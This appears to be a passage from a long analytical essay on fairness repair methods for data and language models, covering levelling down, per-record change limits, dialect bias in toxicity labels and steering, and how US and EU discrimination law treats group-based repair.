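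Some losses can be justified. Strict egalitarians value equality for its own sake, although few philosophers value nothing else. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept levelling down that removes an entrenched privilege, such as funding for men's college sports that a college couldn't afford to extend to women. They accept it as a protest too, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. Software that equalises rates automatically lacks the deliberate purpose behind these choices.

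They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equality. On the Adult Income data, this raised women's rate of positive predictions to the men's level without lowering the men's. It reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did, and in medicine or lending the extra errors would include unnecessary scans and loans that people can't repay. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets developers set such minimums, such as requiring a model to detect at least 70 per cent of true cases in each group. Here again, the mathematics doesn't determine the figure, so someone has to choose it.

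Levelling down has already occurred in an edited language model. After Karvonen and Marks's midpoint edit for race, Mistral's interview rate fell for Black candidates and did not rise for White ones, whereas Gemma-3 12B's rate rose for both. An engineer therefore has to check each group's rate as well as the gap between them.

### Limiting the change to any one record

A target that is cheap on average can still change some people's records a great deal. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, add a limit for each individual. Their repair changes features and recorded outcomes at random, and for every original record it must satisfy

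average of δ(original record, changed record) ≤ c

Here δ measures how serious a change is, and the average is over the random draws for that one record. The limit c can differ between people, and the user can forbid a change by setting δ to infinity for it. The method keeps the overall distribution of the data as close as possible to the original while respecting this limit and another on how much outcomes may depend on the protected attribute.

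Without the limit on how much each person's record can change, the repair could meet the other requirements by replacing every record with a random one from the whole population. Outcomes would no longer depend on group and the overall distribution would be unchanged, but the records would no longer reliably describe the people they belong to.

A strict limit can rule out full repair. Suppose the admissions school forbids any change of more than 100 points. Among the top 16 per cent of each sex, women score over 200 points more than men of the same rank, so moving both by 100 points can't close the gap. The school has to allow larger changes or accept some remaining difference. A limit also makes sense only if each record is roughly right. If the test understates a man's ability by 150 points, the limit prevents the school from fully correcting his score.

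Calmon and colleagues still need a target for the outcomes. In one version they use the overall rate in the original data, which they acknowledge may perpetuate existing bias. They say that how to choose a fairer target is largely an open question.

In steering, there is less reason to limit how far each point can move. Such a limit protects applicants from arbitrary treatment, but activations have no interests to protect. It would also leave the activations for the most abusive text furthest from the target, because they start furthest away. A limit is more useful for harmless text that a detector flags by mistake.

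### When labels set the target

Steering usually moves only one group of activations, towards those of text that annotators labelled acceptable. Because the labels define the target, the engineer in effect assumes that they are accurate.

That assumption is doubtful for toxicity. African American English has its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews studies in which classifiers trained on standard data sets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

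Newer tests show the problem persists. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, rewrote prompts for image generators in five dialects without changing their meaning. One open-source filter flagged 15.6 per cent of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4 per cent in African American English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English. In some cases, dialect reduced flagging instead. The same filter flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed more toxic prompts when they were in African American English.

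Language models used as annotators also show the bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on 20 short messages, each written in both dialects. Eighteen models rated the African American English versions as toxic more often, and the average gap across models was 9 percentage points.

A simple calculation shows how such labels could affect steering. Suppose half of a set of comments are in African American English, half are in standard English, and a fifth of each half is abusive. Annotators recognise all the abuse but also label a fifth of the harmless comments in African American English as toxic. That dialect then makes up 64 per cent of the comments labelled toxic and 44 per cent of those labelled acceptable. If abuse shifts activations by v and the dialect shifts them by d, the difference between the two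 means is

0.71 v + 0.20 d

Subtracting this vector pushes the model away from the dialect as well as from abuse, even though text in the dialect was no more abusive than other text. If the engineer steers hard enough to cancel v completely, the push against the dialect grows to 0.28 d.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that reducing toxicity can suppress language related to identity. However, Kim and colleagues found that a method which steers an image generator's internal states was relatively robust to dialect, unlike the text filters. The usual tests of steering could easily miss the problem. Perplexity and MMLU don't measure whether a model can still write in a dialect, and a toxicity classifier with the same bias as the labels would score the loss of the dialect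 as an improvement.

The remedy for the virology requests also works here. Comparing toxic with acceptable comments within each dialect cancels d, even though the labels are still wrong. The only drawback is a weaker push against abuse. Some of d would remain if annotators mislabelled mainly the comments with the strongest dialect features.

### Agreed and contested targets

Some targets are largely undisputed, such as a chatbot that doesn't threaten its users. Stopping the threats takes away nothing that anyone is entitled to, so the levelling-down objection has no force and it makes sense to move all the way to the target. People disagree more about politeness, political balance or "professional" language, and these targets burden some groups more than others. Agreement among annotators is a poor test of which kind a target is, unless the annotators include people from the groups that the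 edit affects.

Dialect is a clear example of a contested target because researchers have already steered models towards it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models were more likely to continue text in standard English even when the user had written in African American English. The researchers computed steering vectors from 7,000 pairs of matching texts and added them at four layers. The models then became more likely to match the user's dialect, improving about twice as much as with the best alternative, and largely kept their fluency in standard English.

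The operation is the same as in steering against toxicity, but biased toxicity labels would push in roughly the opposite direction. Here too, the right target depends on the user, because earlier research that the paper cites found that Black users want to choose for themselves when a model uses the dialect.

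## Whether the law permits repair by group

Feldman and colleagues designed their repair to address disparate impact, the concept in US discrimination law that concerns unequal results. The repair may violate a separate rule against disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. In their admissions example, a woman and a man both score 500, and the repair changes her score to 437.5 and his to 625. No US court has decided whether an organisation may repair data in this way, so lawyers have to reason from cases about promotion exams, pensions and college places.

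### From Griggs to Ricci

The legal doctrine of disparate impact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they predicted good work. An appeals court had allowed them because it found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

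Twenty years later Congress wrote the idea into Title VII, the part of the Act that covers employment, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. A worker must first show that a practice selects one group much less often than another, with the 80 per cent rule as a rough guide. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the worker can win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

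The rule against disparate treatment protects individuals. Title VII, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), forbids an employer to discriminate against "any individual" because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An accurate statistic about a group does not excuse discriminating against its members. Los Angeles once made female employees pay more into a pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held this illegal in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The average was right, but many of the women who paid extra would not live longer than the average man.

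The two concepts conflicted in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, had given promotion exams to 118 firefighters. About 60 per cent of the white candidates passed, compared with 30 per cent of the Black and Hispanic candidates. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city threw out the results, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued. The Court ruled for them, five to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which an employer could justify only with a *strong basis in evidence* that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

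Feldman and colleagues saw that this creates an "interesting circularity" for any repair. An employer whose data produce unequal results risks a suit from the disadvantaged group, but if it uses group membership to correct the results, anyone whose position got worse may sue.

A data set fails the test in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* if someone could use it to select the groups at very different rates. Failing the test does not legally justify repair by group, because liability also depends on whether the selection is job-related and whether a better alternative exists. The Supreme Court held in *Ricci* that a large gap in pass rates is not by itself a strong basis in evidence for expecting liability. An employer that has such evidence would probably be safer replacing its exam than adjusting the scores by race.

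### The practice Congress banned in 1991

Feldman and colleagues write that their approach resembles selection practices that "have recently received legal scrutiny". They may mean a Texas law they discuss, which admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas. The law compares students only with others at the same school, much as the repair compares people only with others in the same group.

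An older practice, *race norming*, resembles the repair more closely. In the 1980s public employment offices in the United States gave job seekers a test called the General Aptitude Test Battery and reported each person's score as a percentile within their own racial group. A Black applicant who did better than 70 per cent of Black test-takers received a 70, and so did a white applicant who did better than 70 per cent of white test-takers.

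The percentile used in race norming is F(x), the first step of Feldman and colleagues' repair. The second step, Q, converts the percentile to a score on a shared scale without changing anyone's rank. An employer that takes the highest scorers would therefore hire the same people after race norming as after full repair, apart from ties.

A committee of the National Research Council defended race norming in 1989, partly because the test's errors screened out capable minority applicants more often than capable white ones. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The provision, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), prohibits employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs for them or acting to "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

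The wording covers both the repair of a hiring test and separate pass marks, which Lipton and colleagues found more accurate than hiding the attribute from the classifier. It contains no exception for biased tests. On a plain reading, an employer couldn't defend the adjustment even by proving that the test understates one group's ability. The employer would have to change the test or stop using it.

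Feldman and colleagues tried their repair on the New Haven exam scores, using the city's pass mark of 70 per cent. The pass rates failed the 80 per cent rule before repair and met it after enough repair, which the researchers describe as reaching a "legal value". New Haven would almost certainly have broken the 1991 ban if it had promoted firefighters on those repaired scores. The majority in *Ricci* drew on the ban to reason that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it may not take the larger step of discarding the test for the same reason, unless it has the strong evidence that the ruling requires.

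The ban doesn't apply to loans or college admissions. Within employment, it is unclear what counts as a test. Software that scores applicants for suitability serves the same purpose as an exam, so a court might well treat its score as a test result. Years of experience or a list of past employers looks less like a test result, although repairing those features can have the same effect on who gets hired as repairing the score.

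### Is repair disparate treatment?

Outside the 1991 ban, someone who thinks repair is illegal has to argue from the general rule. The argument has four premises:

1. The repair uses the protected attribute.
2. It changes the information on which the organisation judges individuals.
3. It makes those changes because of the group each person belongs to.
4. No recognised exception applies.

Feldman and colleagues accept the use of the attribute in repair. They imagine an employer that may not consider sex when deciding. They remove sex from the data the classifier receives, but say the repair process "does still get to know" it. The classifier therefore receives numbers that someone calculated using each person's sex. The distinction between receiving sex and receiving those numbers seems small if the calculation decides the outcome.

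However, using the attribute is not illegal in itself. Large US employers report the race and sex of their staff to the government every year, and nobody could check for disparate impact without such records. In the 2022 article *Race-Aware Algorithms*, employment law professor Pauline Kim argues more broadly that the law has never forbidden every race-conscious step. She also argues that many ways of removing bias from a model are not disparate treatment, because nobody is entitled to a decision from a flawed model.

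Whether a repair changes how an organisation judges individuals depends partly on when it happens. In *Ricci* the Court distinguished discarding a test's results from designing a fairer test before anyone takes it, and it allowed employers to consider race at the design stage. Kim relied on this distinction in an earlier article, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, to argue that an employer may audit a model and revise it for future use. The firefighters in *Ricci* had studied for months for an exam whose results the city then threw out, but future applicants have no comparable stake in the current version of a model.

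An employer that repairs only its training data has a stronger legal position, because it changes nobody's application. But this method works worst, because a classifier trained on repaired scores can treat the groups very unequally when it receives unrepaired ones. To make the treatment equal, the employer has to repair each applicant's score as it arrives, which means altering individual results.

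In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman offers a reason to resist the third premise. The premise looks easy to establish for a group-aware map, because the woman with 500 would have received 625 if she had been a man. But a fact can predict something for one group and not for another. Unstable housing, for instance, might be a weaker predictor of reoffending for a Black defendant than for a white defendant. Hellman argues that using race to decide which information is relevant differs from using it to set a more lenient standard, and that the law is more open to the first use than people assume.

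Hellman's distinction would help a repair based on evidence. Suppose men with 500 did as well on the course as women with 750. Giving both 625 would then correct a measurement that means different things for different groups. But Feldman and colleagues' formula produces the same 625 whether or not this is true, since it uses only the scores. *Manhart* is also a serious obstacle under Title VII, because the pension fund's information about women was accurate too. Her argument seems more promising where neither that case nor the 1991 ban applies.

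Jason Bent, another legal scholar, puts more weight on exceptions. In his 2020 paper *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, he concludes that US law leaves room for some race-aware algorithm design as a form of affirmative action. In 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court upheld voluntary plans that gave preference to Black or female workers in jobs that had long excluded them. Those plans were temporary and did not unnecessarily harm other workers. An employer could make a repair temporary, but full repair changes almost everyone's score, and repair to the midpoint lowers one whole group's scores. A court could see these changes as more than the aim requires.

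Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst were less optimistic in their influential 2016 article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They warned that after *Ricci*, an employer that tries to correct biased data could face a disparate treatment claim. Their worry seems justified for a group-aware map applied to applicants, where the first three premises hold and only the exceptions remain. Kim's position is more convincing when an employer changes a model before using it on anyone, provided the finished model does not need group membership as an input.

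### After Students for Fair Admissions

All five scholars wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* in June 2023. The Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by considering race in admissions. The relevant rule is the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause for public universities and, for private ones, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

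The Court objected that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a judge to measure. It also objected that the programmes had no clear end and that, because places were limited, giving some applicants an advantage because of race put others at a disadvantage.

A repair avoids the complaint about vagueness because it has a numerical goal, which is zero distance between the groups' distributions. But that goal probably weakens its legal position. If the groups are racial, zero distance is a form of racial balance, and the Court has repeatedly called racial balancing for its own sake unconstitutional. A university that repaired applicants' test scores by race would very likely lose, although no court has heard such a case.

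The admissions example uses sex, which the ruling did not address. The constitutional standard for sex is somewhat less strict than the one for race. Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, does not cover admissions to private undergraduate colleges. Such a college might be free to apply a formula to sex that it could not apply to race.

The effect on private employers is indirect, because the Court did not interpret Title VII and the Equal Protection Clause doesn't bind private firms. But Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that Title VI and Title VII use nearly the same language. In 2025 the Court also held unanimously, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, that members of a majority group need no more evidence than anyone else to bring a Title VII claim. A man or a white applicant whose score was lowered by a repair could therefore sue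 without extra evidence. This leaves less room for Bent's exceptions than there was when he wrote.

Policies that help a group without identifying its members are in a better legal position. Thomas Jefferson, a selective public high school in Virginia, stopped using an entrance exam and reserved places for the best students at each local middle school, partly to admit a more diverse class. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting. As in the Texas plan, students compete within their school rather than within their race. Feldman and colleagues note that a repair can also group people by an attribute other than the protected one. But school is only a rough proxy for race, so a repair by school would leave some of the racial difference in place.

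### Federal policy on disparate impact since 2025

The US government is now much less likely to bring a disparate-impact case. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims "to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible (quoted in the law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14281*). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order requires agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and requires the Attorney General to repeal or amend the Title VI regulations that contain them.

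The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order misunderstands the law, and that agencies are under pressure to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing settlements. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations.

A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so disparate-impact liability remains in Title VII and workers can still sue. In 2024 a federal judge in California let disparate-impact claims go ahead against Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants.

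Still, when Feldman and colleagues wrote in 2014, a US employer could reasonably fear government action more for leaving a disparity alone than for trying to fix it. By late 2026, the government was treating the fix as more likely to be unlawful than the disparity. An employer would now be under less legal pressure to repair its data by group, and would take a greater legal risk by doing so.

### Colorado and the dispute over "truthful outputs"

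In July 2025 Trump signed a separate order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral, and it cites manipulating how models represent race or sex as an example of what to avoid. The order does not make it illegal for a company to edit its model to balance how it represents race or sex, but a company that does so could lose government customers.

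A third order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), went further in December 2025 and targeted state laws. In it, Trump claims that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify those that require models to alter "truthful outputs". Another law firm, ZwillGen, calls this a notable reversal because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had earlier treated algorithmic bias itself as a legal risk for companies.

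Whether a repair makes a model less truthful depends on what its output represents. At the invented bank described earlier, experienced workers are more likely to repay a mortgage than young ones. If the bank's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, a repair that makes the estimates alike for the two groups will make some of them wrong, and the administration's complaint has some merit.

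The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested are different, because they favoured Black and female candidates among otherwise identical résumés. Editing the models to remove that preference hides no fact about anyone's qualifications, and the administration says it opposes preferences of that sort. A recommendation to interview someone is also more a decision than a statement of fact, so it is hard to say what a truthful version would be. Nobody has yet had to argue these distinctions in court.

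The FTC addressed the same theme on July 1, 2026, in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In the summary, the FTC warns that a company may deceive consumers if it decides to "alter or steer" a system's output against consumers' reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law. The company can avoid this by clearly disclosing that the system pursues other aims. "Steer" has its ordinary meaning here and covers any method of changing outputs, including editing activations, training and written instructions.

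PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, gives the most detailed account of how this theory would affect state law. Federal law overrides a state law if nobody can comply with both, and the FTC argues that a state cannot force a company to deceive its customers. But a company that adjusts its model to comply with Colorado's law and tells users so seems able to obey both, which weakens the argument. PPC Land reports that no court had tested the theory as of July 2026. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue in their response to the FTC that the proposal is vague, that it conflicts with the First Amendment's protection of speech, and that the FTC does not have the power over state law that it claims.

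The closest thing to a court case about repair is a challenge to Colorado's law, which Elon Musk's company xAI filed on April 9, 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports that xAI calls the law too vague to follow and objects to its exemption for systems that increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit, arguing that Colorado violates the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent even unintentional disparate impact. In a passage quoted by the law firm Proskauer, the government contends that the law "effectively requires developers and deployers to expressly use demographic characteristics" when they build and use models.

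This turns the circularity in *Ricci* into a constitutional argument. If a duty to avoid unequal results always forces someone to sort people by race, the duty may be unconstitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia had predicted this argument in *Ricci*, writing that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection.

The weak point in the government's argument is the word "requires". A company needs demographic data to find out whether its model has unequal effects, but it can often reduce them without using anyone's race in a decision. For instance, it can drop a proxy that adds little accuracy or choose the least unequal of several equally accurate models. Group-blind methods don't always reduce the inequality much, though, as Lipton and colleagues found with their admissions data. The government's argument therefore gets stronger as a law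 demands more equality.

The court may never reach that question. On April 27 it temporarily barred Colorado's Attorney General from enforcing the law. The legislature then replaced the law with one that focuses on disclosure and consumer rights, although PPC Land notes that the FTC sees many of the same problems in the new version. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in early October that the state would hold a hearing on detailed rules on October 26 and that the new law would take effect on January 1, 2027. Enforcement was still suspended, and the suit was continuing without a ruling on the constitutional claims.

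### Sensitive data in the European Union

European law may prevent an organisation from holding the information that a repair needs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about race, health, religion and certain other sensitive matters, with some exceptions. The prohibition does not cover sex, so a repair for sex faces fewer obstacles than one for race.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, added an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. They must also protect the data, keep them from other organisations and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and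 to organisations that use AI systems. The proposal was part of a package of amendments that became law, with changes, in 2026.

The duty to delete is easier to meet with some repairs than with others. LEACE needs group labels only while an engineer fits it, so the provider can delete them afterwards. Feldman and colleagues' map needs the group of every new applicant for as long as it is in use. A provider using that map would have to argue that correcting the bias never ends, which fits poorly with an exception meant to be narrow. This is an inference from the text of the 2024 Act.

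An organisation that is allowed to process the data may still not be allowed to treat people differently. EU law has its own versions of the two US concepts, called direct and indirect discrimination, and allows some positive action for disadvantaged groups. The EU's Court of Justice has resisted automatic preferences. In 1995, in *Kalanke*, it rejected a rule of the German city-state of Bremen that gave women priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule from another German state because an individual man could still get the job on his own merits. A fixed formula applied to every score looks more like the rule the Court rejected. The adjustable parameter θ from *Matching Code and Law* lets an organisation choose a weaker repair, but the repair is still automatic.

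### Which edits to a model raise the same problem

For a neural network, the legal questions depend on what the edit needs to know about each case.

| Method | Uses group labels for fitting | Uses each new person's group | Same input always gets the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues' repair | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate pass marks | Yes | Yes | No |
| LEACE, or the midpoint edit in hiring models | Yes | No | Yes |
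| Steering with a gender detector | Yes | Guesses it | Yes |

The midpoint edit that Karvonen and Marks used in hiring models has the best legal prospects. It applies one function to every résumé, and an engineer can build it in before anyone applies, which fits what the Court said in *Ricci* about design. It resembles covering the names on application forms, which is also motivated by concern about race but treats each applicant alike. Title VII also gives employers a reason to make the edit, because it forbids decisions in which race or sex was a "motivating factor". An employer that knows its model favours one group among identical résumés would find it hard to justify using the model unchanged, though courts have not settled whether a model's dependence on race counts as the employer's motive.

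An opponent could reply that the engineer used racial labels to compute the direction and chose the edit for its racial effect. In the Harvard case, the Court warned universities against doing indirectly what they may not do directly. This objection is weak when the groups are equally qualified, because the edit then makes decisions depend less on race. It is stronger when qualifications differ between groups, because an edit that equalises the group means can give equally qualified people of different races different scores. The 1991 ban might then also apply, if a court regarded the model's score as a test result and the edit as altering it on the basis of race.

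A repair that uses a detector is harder to classify. Singh and colleagues used a small network to guess gender from an activation and moved only the activations it labelled male. Mathematically, the detector and the edit form a single function that treats identical activations identically, but in practice the system sorts people by apparent sex and handles them differently. A court would probably care more about the sorting than about whether the system read a person's sex from a form or guessed it.

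Most behaviours that developers want to remove involve no protected group. Moving toxic activations onto the civil distribution discriminates against nobody, even if the same formula would be illegal for a hiring test. The 1991 ban, *Ricci* and the Harvard ruling then do not apply, and consumer law becomes more important. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) reads the FTC's proposal as raising no objection to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. Steering a chatbot's political answers without telling users is closer to what the FTC has in mind. PPC Land points out that the proposal does not define the line between ordinary safety training and ideological steering.

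Discrimination law can still apply to an edit because of its side effects. Suppose biased toxicity labels gave a steering vector a component against African American English, and an employer uses the steered model to score applicants' writing. Nobody would have used race at any stage, so there would be no obvious disparate treatment. But if the model marked down Black applicants for a dialect that has nothing to do with the job, they could bring a disparate impact claim, the kind that succeeded in *Griggs*.
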